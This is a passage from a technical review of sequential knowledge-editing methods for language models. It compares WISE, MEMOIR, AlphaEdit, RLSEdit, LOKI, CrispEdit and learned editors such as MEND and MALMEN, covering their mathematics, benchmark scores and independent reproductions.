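Many of those failures were partial. For example, when asked who designed Lahti Town Hall, the edited model answered "Wime Kaurismäki" instead of the target, "Aki Kaurismäki".

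Training the router accounts for some of the lost edits. Without the routing loss, efficacy after 1,000 edits rose from 0.77 to 0.84 and generalization from 0.72 to 0.79, but locality fell from 1.00 to 0.72. Storing the answers competes with separating the prompts because the same matrix has to do both.

For longer sequences, WISE can keep several side memories and use the one with the highest score. After 3,000 edits, this version averaged 0.73 over the three metrics, barely above the 0.71 of a single merged memory. With perfect routing, it would have averaged 0.82, so the side memories still held most of the facts, but the router chose the right memory only about 60% of the time.

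Wang and colleagues suspect that ZsRE edits resemble each other too closely, so that several memories respond strongly to the same prompt. Routing accuracy rose to nearly 88% when they trained each new memory to stay inactive on a sample of earlier edits, which requires keeping those edits.

The overhead is modest. A single merged memory adds 0.64% to the parameter count of LLaMA-2-7B, 4% to its GPU memory and about 3% to its response time, however many edits it holds. With several memories, the delay grows with the number of edits and reaches about 7% at 3,000. Making the edits is slower, at about 14 seconds each in the ZsRE run, which took about four hours.

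### What the router guarantees

As with a codebook, an input that scores below the cutoff ε gets exactly the original output, including any refusal. For an input that scores above ε, the layer uses W′, which contains every edit in the shard or merged memory, so an unrelated prompt can pick up a mixture of changes. Because the routing score is the size of the change in the layer's output, any input wrongly routed to W′ has that output shifted by more than ε.

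A locality score of 1.00 therefore means that none, or almost none, of the unrelated prompts in the test crossed the cutoff, so the score depends on which prompts the researchers used. WISE trains with a different unrelated prompt for each edit, and its ZsRE test takes unrelated prompts from Natural Questions, a set of general questions. As with codebooks, success on these prompts is weak evidence of success on questions that share a subject with an edit.

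Even on ZsRE, reported results for WISE's router differ widely. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues report a locality of 1.00 for WISE after 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.51 after as many edits to a model of the same size. It also found that WISE's routing scores for edited, reworded and unrelated prompts overlapped heavily in long sequences, whereas they were clearly separated in the original WISE experiments.

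Both groups were presenting rival methods, and the lower figure calls for particular caution because the REPAIR table's scores for GRACE and DEFER on LLaMA-3 match, to two decimals, the WISE paper's scores for LLaMA-2. The WISE scores differ between the two papers, so they may well come from a new run, but the table is not a reliable independent comparison.

REPAIR is a modified version of WISE. It groups similar edits and trains them toward similar internal representations, which is meant to separate them more clearly from unrelated prompts. It also monitors the error rate of each side memory, deletes the worst one and retrains the failed edits in a new one. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B, it scored 0.68 for efficacy, 0.65 for generalization and 0.89 for locality. It handled fewer than one edit per minute in long runs, about half the speed of WISE.

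After only 100 edits with REPAIR, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell from 65.9% to 63.3%. The router must have sent some exam questions through the side memory, because the original weights had not changed and would have produced the same score on their own.

### How MEMOIR stores and retrieves an edit

MEMOIR gives each edit its own selection of columns in the extra matrix. It leaves W unchanged and adds a matrix of the same size, Wₘ, which starts with zeros everywhere. The layer's output becomes:

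Wk + Wₘ(m ⊙ k)

Here m is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of the key multiplies one column of Wₘ, so a zero in the mask switches that column off. In LLaMA-3-8B, the key has 14,336 entries and the mask keeps 4,096 of them.

To store an edit, MEMOIR takes four steps:

1. It averages the keys of all the prompt's tokens and subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts, which removes features that are large for nearly every prompt.
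2. It marks the 4,096 largest entries of the result. Prompts with similar meanings tend to have similar large entries, so their marks overlap.
3. It moves the marks to new positions with a random shuffle that it chooses once and uses for every prompt. If the shuffle sends position 12 to position 9,031, every prompt with a mark at 12 will use column 9,031.
4. It trains Wₘ to produce the target answer. Only the 4,096 selected columns change, and MEMOIR saves the mask in a list.

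The shuffle is meant to keep edits away from the columns for the model's most active features, where changes would interfere most. It preserves overlap between prompts, because two prompts that share a mark before the shuffle still share one afterwards.

When a new prompt arrives, MEMOIR computes its mask in the same way and finds the saved mask that shares the most marked positions with it. If the two masks share less than 40% of their marked positions, MEMOIR switches Wₘ off and the model uses only its original weights. Otherwise, MEMOIR applies the saved mask instead of the new prompt's own, so a reworded prompt uses exactly the columns that were trained for the edit.

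MEMOIR is partly a codebook because it keeps a growing list of keys. Its keys point to shared weights, whereas GRACE's point to separate vectors. The list takes little space. At one bit per entry, 15,000 masks need about 27 megabytes.

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues tested the parts separately with 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B:

| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
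| Full MEMOIR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| No shuffle | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Random mask fixed for each exact prompt | 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| No matching with saved masks | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The masks have to reflect meaning because, as the third row shows, a reworded prompt otherwise gets an unrelated random mask and the model doesn't retrieve the edit. In the last row, every prompt uses its own mask and Wₘ is always active, and about a third of unrelated answers change. Sparse storage reduces interference between edits, but MEMOIR's perfect locality comes from the router.

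The masks also overlap far more than the paper's phrase "distinct parameter subsets" might suggest. Each mask covers two sevenths of the columns, so even two random masks would share about 29% of their columns. The average column is used in about 286 of the first 1,000 edits and nearly 4,300 of the first 15,000, so MEMOIR spreads out the overwriting but doesn't prevent it.

### MEMOIR at 7,000 and 15,000 edits

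The longest comparison in *MEMOIR* uses nearly all the available ZsRE samples and edits LLaMA-3-8B one fact at a time:

| Method | Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 7,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 7,000 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| WISE | 7,000 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| AlphaEdit | 7,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
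| MEMOIR | 7,000 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| GRACE | 15,000 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| WISE | 15,000 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| AlphaEdit | 15,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| MEMOIR | 15,000 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

There is no MEMIT result at 15,000 edits. The AlphaEdit paper tested its method with 100 edits per step, so applying one edit per step probably contributes to AlphaEdit's near-zero scores.

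WISE loses more than half of its edits but does not collapse; its locality stays at 1.00. MEMOIR loses edits much more slowly, though its efficacy falls from 0.94 at 1,000 edits to 0.87 at 15,000.

WISE may have been at a disadvantage on LLaMA-3, because Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues cut its training from 70 steps per edit to 30 to save computation. They also used 30 steps for MEMOIR, but the shorter training seems to have hurt WISE's results more, since its efficacy was only 0.62 after 100 edits, compared with 0.90 on LLaMA-2-7B. For LLaMA-2-7B, they took WISE's scores from its original paper, and MEMOIR was still clearly ahead after 1,000 edits, with an average of 0.96 against 0.83.

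*LadderEdit* reports much lower scores for MEMOIR than the original MEMOIR paper does. In its experiments with LLaMA-3-8B, MEMOIR averaged 0.76 after 1,000 ZsRE edits, with a locality of 0.80, compared with 0.93 and 1.00 in the original paper. The cause of the gap is unclear, but the gap is large enough that MEMOIR's results need independent replication.

Questions close to the edited fact are harder for both editors. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues also used RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether the right answers change after an edit and the rest stay the same. In one example, the edit changes the country of the Academy Award for Best Picture from the United States to the Wassoulou Empire, a former state in West Africa. The model should then place the award in Africa, but its answers about the award's other attributes should stay the same.

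After 100 such edits to LLaMA-3-8B, MEMOIR gave the edited answer 98% of the time but drew the right inference only 20% of the time. WISE scored 68% and 10%. On other attributes of the same subject, MEMOIR scored 0.59 and WISE 0.06. The comparison includes no score for the unedited model, so it's hard to say how much of this shortfall the edits caused. Still, MEMOIR's 0.59 is well below its 1.00 on general questions, and storing edits in weights has not solved the problem of getting models to infer the facts that follow from an edit.

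### Keeping edits from overwriting each other

*Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) measured forgetting in WISE by testing its first 50 edits immediately after they were made and again after 3,000 edits. Efficacy on those 50 edits fell by an average of 36% and generalization by 33%.

Their own editor, KDE, keeps WISE's copied matrix and routing score but replaces the random masks. It saves the main directions of the keys from earlier edits as the columns of a matrix C, which are at right angles to each other and have length one. Before each new update, it removes the part of the gradient G that lies along those directions:

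G′ = G − GCCᵀ

If an old key k lies entirely within the saved directions, then CCᵀk = k and G′k = Gk − Gk = 0, so the new update leaves the output for that key unchanged. KDE saves only the main directions, so the protection is approximate.

After 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, KDE scored 0.95 for efficacy, 0.86 for generalization and 0.94 for locality. Its locality was lower than WISE's perfect score, but it retained many more edits.

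Xu and colleagues also found that the routing loss becomes harmful in long sequences of edits. After 2,000 edits, KDE averaged 0.71 with it and 0.88 without it. Locality was also better without it, at 0.89 against 0.79, whereas removing the same kind of loss from WISE had lowered locality. They think that learning new answers and separating prompts interfere more with each other as edits accumulate, until training can do neither well. KDE therefore trains for both goals at first and later concentrates on the answers. Xu and colleagues report stable results up to 5,000 edits, but the protected directions must eventually run out, since a key in LLaMA-2-7B has only 11,008 dimensions.

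LadderEdit's separate modules avoid overwriting altogether, but 10,000 of them for LLaMA-3-8B take up 100.93 GB at full size. LadderEdit reduces this to 19.44 GB by compressing each module to the smallest size at which its edit still passes a check. About 80% of edits pass at the smallest available size. WISE's single side memory for LLaMA-2-7B takes up 0.18 GB.

LadderEdit's locality of 0.98 after 50,000 edits was also measured without a router. The researchers supplied the correct module for each test prompt, so no router had to pick one out of 50,000. The result is comparable to WISE's score with perfect routing, and a deployed system would do worse whenever its router chose the wrong module.

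In the same comparison, LadderEdit lists scores for WISE and GRACE on Qwen2.5-7B after 10,000 and 50,000 WikiBigEdit edits. These scores are identical to MEMOIR's figures for LLaMA-3 after 7,000 and 15,000 ZsRE edits, so they are not independent evidence about long sequences either.

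## Writing edits only where they do not disturb stored knowledge: AlphaEdit and its successors

Codebooks and side memories have to detect which inputs an edit applies to, and most of their failures come from that step. Writing the edit into the original matrix W avoids that step, adds no storage or delay, and reaches any prompt whose key resembles the edited one. The drawback is that it also changes the outputs for other keys, as in ROME and MEMIT.

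Fang and colleagues' AlphaEdit limits that side effect much as KDE does inside a side memory, but it edits the original weights and protects what the model learned in training. It allows updates only in directions that stored facts don't use, so in theory W can store new facts and still return exactly the same values for old ones.

### From MEMIT to AlphaEdit

MEMIT minimizes the error on new facts and the error on old facts together, so it accepts a little of both. AlphaEdit removes the error on old facts from the objective and makes it a constraint.

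Fang and colleagues represent what the model already knows with 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, each a triple of subject, relation and object. They stack the facts' keys as the columns of a matrix K₀. An update Δ to the weights W preserves all these facts if ΔK₀ = 0, because then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀. The update directions that meet this condition form the null space of K₀.

K₀ is too large to work with directly. The smaller matrix K₀K₀ᵀ has the same null space and measures only 14,336 by 14,336 in LLaMA3-8B. AlphaEdit decomposes it:

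K₀K₀ᵀ = UΛUᵀ

The columns of U are directions at right angles to each other. Each has an eigenvalue in Λ, which measures how strongly the sampled keys use that direction. AlphaEdit keeps the columns whose eigenvalue is zero, calls them Û, and builds the projector:

P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a key by P removes everything except its part in the unused directions. For the sampled keys nothing is left, so PK₀ = 0, and any update of the form ΔP leaves their values unchanged. AlphaEdit then looks for the Δ that minimizes:

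‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term fits the new keys K₁ to their target values V₁. The second is a ridge penalty that keeps the update small. The third penalizes any change to the outputs for Kₚ, the keys of earlier edits. Only this penalty protects earlier edits, whereas a hard constraint protects the Wikipedia facts.

The solution has a closed form, which Fang and colleagues set beside the sequential version of MEMIT:

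AlphaEdit: ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

MEMIT: Δ = RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

As before, R is the gap between the target values and the current ones. The AlphaEdit formula has no K₀K₀ᵀ term because P serves the same purpose. P doesn't depend on the edits, so AlphaEdit computes it once per model and reuses it.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that keys have only two entries and that the model stores one fact, with the key (1, 0). The unused direction is (0, 1), and P sets the first entry of any key to zero. Someone now edits a fact whose key is (0.6, 0.8). Let r be the requested change in that key's output. With a ridge weight of 1 and no earlier edits, the updates with and without the projector are:

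with P: r · (0, 0.8) / (1 + 0.64) = r · (0, 0.49)

without P: r · (0.6, 0.8) / (1 + 1) = r · (0.3, 0.4)

Multiplying each update by a key gives the change in that key's output. The projected update produces 39% of the requested change (0.49 × 0.8) and does not change the stored fact's output. The unprojected update produces 50% (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8), but it also shifts the stored fact's output by 30% of r.

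The ridge penalty keeps both updates below 100%. With a ridge weight of 0.01, the projected update would reach 98%, but the weight change would be two and a half times as large.

Unlike the unprojected update in this example, MEMIT would leave the stored fact intact, as AlphaEdit does, because its term for old keys steers the update into the free direction. The two methods differ more when free directions are scarce, where MEMIT disturbs old facts somewhat and AlphaEdit achieves less of the intended edit.

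AlphaEdit can edit a fact only to the extent that the fact's key extends into directions the sampled keys don't use. If the new key is (1, 0), P maps it to zero, so the update is zero however large the requested change. A key of (0.99, 0.14) would get about 2% of its requested change. This is a problem for a method meant to change facts the model already stores. If the Space Needle's own key were among the 100,000 samples and the projector were exact, AlphaEdit could not change the tower's location to Paris.

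Edits also use up the free directions. Suppose a second edit has the key (0.8, 0.6). The only free direction is still (0, 1), which the first edit already uses. The second edit gets 18% of its requested change and shifts the first edit's output by 24% of the requested amount. Without the penalty for earlier edits, these figures would be 26% and 35%. A real layer has thousands of directions instead of two, but the number is still finite.

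### Scores after 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, 100 per step. The values in the table are percentages. The RECT method keeps only the largest entries of each update.

| Method | CounterFact efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | ZsRE efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 31.9 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 34.6 | 31.3 | 18.5 |
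| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 86.1 | 80.5 | 31.7 |
| GRACE | 96.7 | 50.1 | 72.2 | 93.6 | 1.0 | 31.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 32.6 |

AlphaEdit's scores on reworded prompts are the best argument for editing the weights. GRACE matches AlphaEdit on the edited prompts, but on ZsRE it almost never gives the edited answer when the prompt is reworded. Adding AlphaEdit's projector to MEMIT, RECT and a third editor, PRUNE, also improved their editing scores by 28% on average.

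But specificity on CounterFact fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Specificity is measured with prompts about subjects close to the edited ones, and the projector did not preserve all of the model's answers to them. ZsRE, which is less sensitive to spillover, shows no such loss.

AlphaEdit's gain over MEMIT is also much smaller on older models. On GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.6% efficacy and 63.6% specificity on CounterFact, while AlphaEdit reached 99.8% and 75.5%.

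Generated text shows a difference between MEMIT and AlphaEdit that efficacy does not measure. One edit changes the location of Lower Assam, a region of India, to Romania. When asked to continue a sentence about how to get there, GPT-2 XL wrote mostly disconnected phrases about seas and islands after MEMIT's edits. After AlphaEdit's edits, it wrote fluent travel advice set in Romania, although it wrongly named Bari as the capital.

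### Why old facts still move

The guarantee covers only the keys in K₀, which are sampled from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, a small part of what a model knows. The constraint does not specifically cover keys for code, conversation or refusals, so these are protected only to the extent that they share directions with the keys of the sampled facts. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes more generally that a projector estimated from a finite sample of keys can only be approximate.

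AlphaEdit doesn't exactly protect even the sampled facts. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no zero eigenvalues. The sampled keys use every direction at least slightly, so any update disturbs at least some of them. AlphaEdit works around this by treating eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero.

Suppose the model in the two-dimensional example stores a second fact, with the key (1, 0.05). The two stored keys now span both dimensions, so no direction is orthogonal to both. But the direction in which their components are smallest has an eigenvalue of about 0.001, which is below the cutoff, so AlphaEdit still writes there. An edit with the key (0.6, 0.8) then shifts each stored fact's output by about 1.2% of the requested change. One shift this small hardly matters, but the shifts add up when many edits move the outputs in the same direction.

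Liu and colleagues measured the total leak as the size of the change in the outputs for K₀. Over 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's leak kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit's hard constraint can leak more than MEMIT's soft penalty because AlphaEdit drops the error on old facts from its objective. Within the directions it treats as free, only the ridge penalty limits how much the outputs for old facts change.

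AlphaEdit also computes P only once, from the unedited model. As edits accumulate, more of their keys lie in directions that P still marks as free. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports that this overlap grows several orders of magnitude larger than with its own method, which updates the projector as edits arrive. Updating the projector gives earlier edits the same hard protection as the Wikipedia facts, but each step uses up some of the remaining free directions, as in KDE.

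### How much of the work the projector does

AlphaEdit's penalty on changes to earlier edits may matter as much as its projector. Liu and colleagues compared versions of the methods with and without that penalty over 2,000 edits. With the penalty, edits lasted better, as expected. The model also kept more of its general ability, which was surprising because the penalty applies only to edited facts.

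Their explanation is that edits share directions, so without the penalty each update moves the weights further from where they started along those directions. With the earlier keys in the formula, a new update avoids directions that previous edits have used. Liu and colleagues prove that the total weight change is then smaller, provided that the updates don't cancel each other out.

They also tested whether any restraint on the weights would work. They doubled MEMIT's weight on old keys from 15,000 to 30,000, replaced the keys of earlier edits with random ones, and tried RECT. All of these slowed the drift somewhat but noticeably reduced efficacy. The restraint therefore has to use the keys of the actual edits.

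BetaEdit combines these findings by putting the penalty on K₀ back into the projected problem, to limit the leak, and recomputing the projector every 1,000 edits from both the Wikipedia facts and the earlier edits. Liu and colleagues report that it remains effective after 10,000 edits, when most competing methods have near-zero efficacy. *FisherEdit* (2026) examines the same question with ablations meant to separate the effect of AlphaEdit's projector from the effects of its regularization strength and eigenvalue cutoff.

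### Rerunning AlphaEdit

In June 2026, Suresh and Hariharan published a reproduction of AlphaEdit that used the released code. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, they got 99.3% efficacy, 93.4% generalization and 69.0% specificity, all within about a point of the original figures. The ZsRE scores were equally close, as were most of the scores for GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

The rerun did not reproduce the original paper's scores for fluency and consistency, which are measured on freely generated text. On LLaMA3-8B, consistency after editing was 3.4, against 32.4 in the original. Much of that gap can't come from the edits, because the unedited model scored only 3.6 in the rerun, against 24.1 in the original. Suresh and Hariharan suspected the code's text generator, which seems to mishandle prompts of different lengths when it processes them together. Replacing it brought the unedited model's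 consistency closer to the published value, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text, and the researchers could not determine whether the remaining fault lies in the code or in the edited weights. For now, the evidence for AlphaEdit's efficacy is much stronger than the evidence that it preserves fluent writing.

The method did not work on every newer model. These are the results after 2,000 edits, with the unedited model's efficacy for comparison:

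| Model | CounterFact efficacy before | After | Specificity after | ZsRE efficacy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.3 | 91.7 | 60.0 | 29.9 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 66.5 | 32.7 | 92.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.7 | 99.8 | 80.0 | 40.9 | 96.8 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 46.4 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 12.8 | 45.3 | 55.2 | 10.9 | 0.4 |

The Phi-3 result is hard to interpret. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the model's merged weight matrices make AlphaEdit look for the subject's key in the wrong place. But in their tests, the unedited model already rated "Berlin" slightly more likely than "Paris" after "The capital of France is". A model that normally writes accurate text should not make that mistake, so the prompt format may be at fault. They also raise this possibility, since Phi-3 is tuned for conversation and may not complete bare sentences.

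The failure on Gemma-2 is more convincing, because the unedited model answered the same question correctly once Suresh and Hariharan had fixed an error in how the test read its tokens. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the token's state, but AlphaEdit calculates its target values as if this didn't happen. This could well explain why the model doesn't learn the new facts. Suresh and Hariharan think the rescaling may also weaken the protection of old facts, but that doesn't follow mathematically, because if W returns exactly the same value for an old key, the rescaled value is the same too. They had to choose the layers and settings for each new model themselves, so better choices might improve some of these results.

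### When AlphaEdit starts to fail

Suresh and Hariharan also extended the sequence to 10,000 edits. They conclude that AlphaEdit is stable up to 3,000 edits and declines after about 5,000, possibly because it runs out of free directions. Their CounterFact efficacy scores are less tidy than that:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
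| LLaMA3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

GPT-J's recovery is very hard to believe. The reported standard errors are consistent with testing on all the edits made so far. An efficacy of 97.8% after 10,000 edits means about 217 failed, so at least 4,783 of the first 5,000 must have worked. Yet those same edits supposedly scored no better than chance when they were the only ones in the model, and writing 5,000 other facts would not restore them.

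Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real. A fault in the 5,000-edit test seems more likely. It would explain why four quite different models scored within a point of each other, and why LLaMA3-8B did nearly as well as before on several general benchmarks after 5,000 edits.

The decline by 10,000 edits has better support, at least for LLaMA3-8B. In *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaEdit for 10,000 CounterFact edits on the same model, also 100 per step, and got an efficacy of 66.8%, close to the 69.4% in the reproduction. But on Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit reached 94.1%. Its limit therefore depends heavily on the model, and a fixed threshold of 5,000 edits is probably too simple.

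### RLSEdit: penalties instead of a hard constraint

Wang, Lyu and colleagues give up the hard constraint. Their editor, RLSEdit, treats the whole sequence as one least-squares problem. After step t, the weights should minimize:

‖WK₁ − V₁‖² + … + ‖WKₜ − Vₜ‖² + λ²‖W − W₀‖² + μ²‖WK₀ − V₀‖²

The first terms fit every edit so far. The λ term penalizes distance from the original weights W₀, and the μ term penalizes changes to a set of old facts. As μ grows without limit, the μ term becomes a hard constraint.

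In the two-dimensional example, with λ and μ both set to 1, RLSEdit makes 45% of the requested change for the first edit and shifts the stored fact by 16% of that change. Both figures fall between those of the projected and unprojected updates. RLSEdit can also make an edit whose key is (1, 0), which AlphaEdit can't. It makes 33% of the requested change and shifts the stored fact by the same amount, because the edit and the fact share a key.

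Solving the whole problem again at every step would be slow, so RLSEdit updates the previous solution, a technique known as recursive least squares:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + (Vₜ − Wₜ₋₁Kₜ)KₜᵀCₜ

Cₜ = (λ²I + μ²K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + … + KₜKₜᵀ)⁻¹

RLSEdit uses the Woodbury identity to compute Cₜ from Cₜ₋₁ by inverting a matrix whose size depends only on the number of new keys, so the computation per step doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. In timed runs of 10,000 edits, RLSEdit was 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast as AlphaEdit.

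This formula is the same as sequential MEMIT with the keys of earlier edits included, except for the λ term and the weight on K₀. RLSEdit is therefore further evidence that retaining earlier keys matters a great deal and that a projector may not be necessary.

These are the CounterFact scores after 10,000 edits, 100 per step, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
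|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | RLSEdit | 89.9 | 72.8 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 58.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLSEdit | 94.5 | 68.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 94.1 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 53.1 | 51.4 | 51.5 |

RLSEdit is clearly better on Llama-3-8B, where it also led on ZsRE, with 81.2% efficacy against 70.0%. The two methods are about equal on Qwen2.5-7B. RLSEdit did best on that model with λ set to zero, which gives it the same form as MEMIT with the keys from earlier edits included. MEMIT scored only 53.1% on Qwen2.5-7B, so the version in this comparison presumably left those keys out.

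Old edits still fade with RLSEdit. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, its efficacy was 81.3% on the first 4,000 edits and 71.2% on the first 500. This was better than any competing method, but chance on CounterFact is around 50%, so the oldest edits had lost much of their effect. Wang, Lyu and colleagues also prove limits on how far the weights and the outputs for old facts can move, but these limits are sums over all the edits, so they can keep growing and don't rule out slow damage.

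### LOKI: no stored keys and no fixed layers

AlphaEdit needs K₀ before it can make its first edit. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) report in *LOKI* that collecting these statistics for Llama-3-8B takes about 56 hours on one A100 GPU, and every new model needs its own. LOKI avoids this by deriving the free directions from the model's weights.

In Llama-3-8B, W turns keys with 14,336 entries into outputs with 4,096, so it must return zero for at least 10,240 independent directions. LOKI changes W only in those directions. The idea is that, after training, W itself shows which directions the model's knowledge uses. LOKI also chooses layers separately for each edit. It picks those whose internal vectors are weakly linked to the model's input and strongly linked to its final output. AlphaEdit always edits layers 4 to 8 of this model, whereas LOKI mostly chose later ones.

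Eskandar and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, W maps to zero every direction in which the training keys have no component. Protecting old facts would require the converse, that the keys have no component in any direction W maps to zero. Suppose W's output depends only on the first entry of a two-entry key. LOKI can then write edits along the second entry, which would change a stored fact with the key (0.8, 0.6). The evidence that LOKI protects old facts is therefore experimental. In Llama-3-8B, the directions LOKI uses are closer to AlphaEdit's than random directions are, but they are not the same.

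After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, made one at a time, LOKI scored 0.91 for efficacy, 0.87 for generalization and 0.88 for locality, while AlphaEdit scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.65. Removing the projection lowered LOKI's locality to 0.49, and replacing its chosen layers with AlphaEdit's fixed ones lowered its generalization to 0.65, so the projection and the layer selection serve different purposes.

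LOKI did especially well on long targets. In the test of correcting false biographies, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 1.14 on the corrected sentences and a locality of 0.85 after 600 edits with LOKI. AlphaEdit collapsed, with a perplexity above 9,000 and a locality of 0.05.

These sequences are much shorter than the 10,000 edits in the RLSEdit experiments, yet LOKI's locality on ZsRE had already fallen from the 0.99 measured after one edit. LOKI can't run out of directions, because W always maps at least 10,240 of them to zero. But since that minimum doesn't shrink as edits accumulate, LOKI can't be setting aside the directions used by every earlier edit. We don't know how well it would do after 10,000 edits.

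### CrispEdit: protecting results instead of outputs

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, argue that AlphaEdit's constraint is too strict. It tries to keep every output of the edited layer the same for the sampled keys, even where later layers would ignore the change. What matters to a user is whether the model still performs well, so CrispEdit limits the loss on a reference set of tasks instead. For a small weight change δ, the increase in that loss is approximately:

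½δᵀGδ

G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a matrix describing how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In directions where the curvature is close to zero, the weights can move far with almost no effect on the loss. CrispEdit trains on the new facts by gradient descent and removes the high-curvature part of each gradient. Estimating the change in loss from curvature alone usually assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of a language model. Ikram and colleagues avoid this assumption by measuring the change with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the part that is linear in the model's outputs.

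For a single layer, CrispEdit provably allows every update direction that AlphaEdit allows. If an update leaves the layer's outputs unchanged, it can't change the loss, but many updates change the outputs without changing the loss. CrispEdit can also edit several layers at once. For a language model, G is far too large to store, so CrispEdit approximates it with products of smaller matrices. Once these are computed, 3,000 edits take six minutes on a single A40 graphics processor.

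Ikram and colleagues report high edit success on LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, for both single batches and sequences of batches, with an average loss of general ability below 1%. They score edits on text the model generates by itself, which is a harder test than comparing the probabilities of two answers. But like AlphaEdit, CrispEdit treats low curvature as if it were zero, and it can reuse curvature computed before any edits. Small disturbances to existing abilities could therefore still build up over a long sequence of edits, and the method protects only abilities that the reference set represents.

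## Learned editors and the normalization step behind million-edit runs

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all locate a fact and search for a new value before changing the weights. Another family of editors skips both steps and converts the gradient of the loss on the target answer directly into a weight update. This family includes MEND, which lost most of its performance within ten sequential edits, but also the editors with the longest runs so far, up to 2 million edits.

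### From a gradient to an update

One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient for any prompt and target answer, even if the prompt has no identifiable subject. This helps with datasets such as FEVER, where each edit changes whether the model labels a claim as true or false. In *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had to extract a subject from every claim before they could use locating methods.

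The raw gradient makes a poor edit because it targets one answer to one prompt, without accounting for rewordings or unrelated prompts. Following it for a few steps is plain fine-tuning, with all its side effects. A learned editor, also called a hypernetwork, is a small network that corrects the gradient before it is applied. It trains on many examples, each consisting of an edit, a rewording and an unrelated question, and learns to produce updates that carry over to the rewording without changing the unrelated answer.

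The size of the gradient is an obstacle, because it has one entry for every weight. A single matrix W in Llama-3-8B has about 59 million. MEND (Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using the fact that, for one token, the gradient is a product of two vectors:

∇W = gkᵀ

Here k is the key that enters the layer, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Together they have only 18,432 entries. MEND's network maps them to new vectors, g′ and k′, whose product is the update.

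Such updates can cancel out when added up over many edits. Suppose a layer has two-entry keys and a single output. One edit needs to raise the output by 1 for the key (1, 0), and another needs to lower it by 1 for the key (0.8, 0.6). The smallest updates that make these edits separately are (1, 0) and (−0.8, −0.6). Their sum, (0.2, −0.6), changes the two outputs by 0.2 and −0.2, a fifth of what the edits need.

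MALMEN (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2024) instead uses least squares to find one update that fits all the requested output changes. In this example, the update is (1, −3), which satisfies both edits exactly but is five times as large as the sum. A ridge penalty therefore trades some accuracy for a smaller update. MEMIT solves a similar problem but gets the requested changes from a separate search for each fact, while MALMEN gets them from the trained network.

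### Why a trained editor goes stale

MEND and MALMEN are trained on gradients of the original model. Every edit changes the weights, so the next gradient comes from a model the editor wasn't trained on. The editor's updates become less accurate, which pushes the weights still further from their original values. Li and colleagues put the limit for such editors at around 100 edits.

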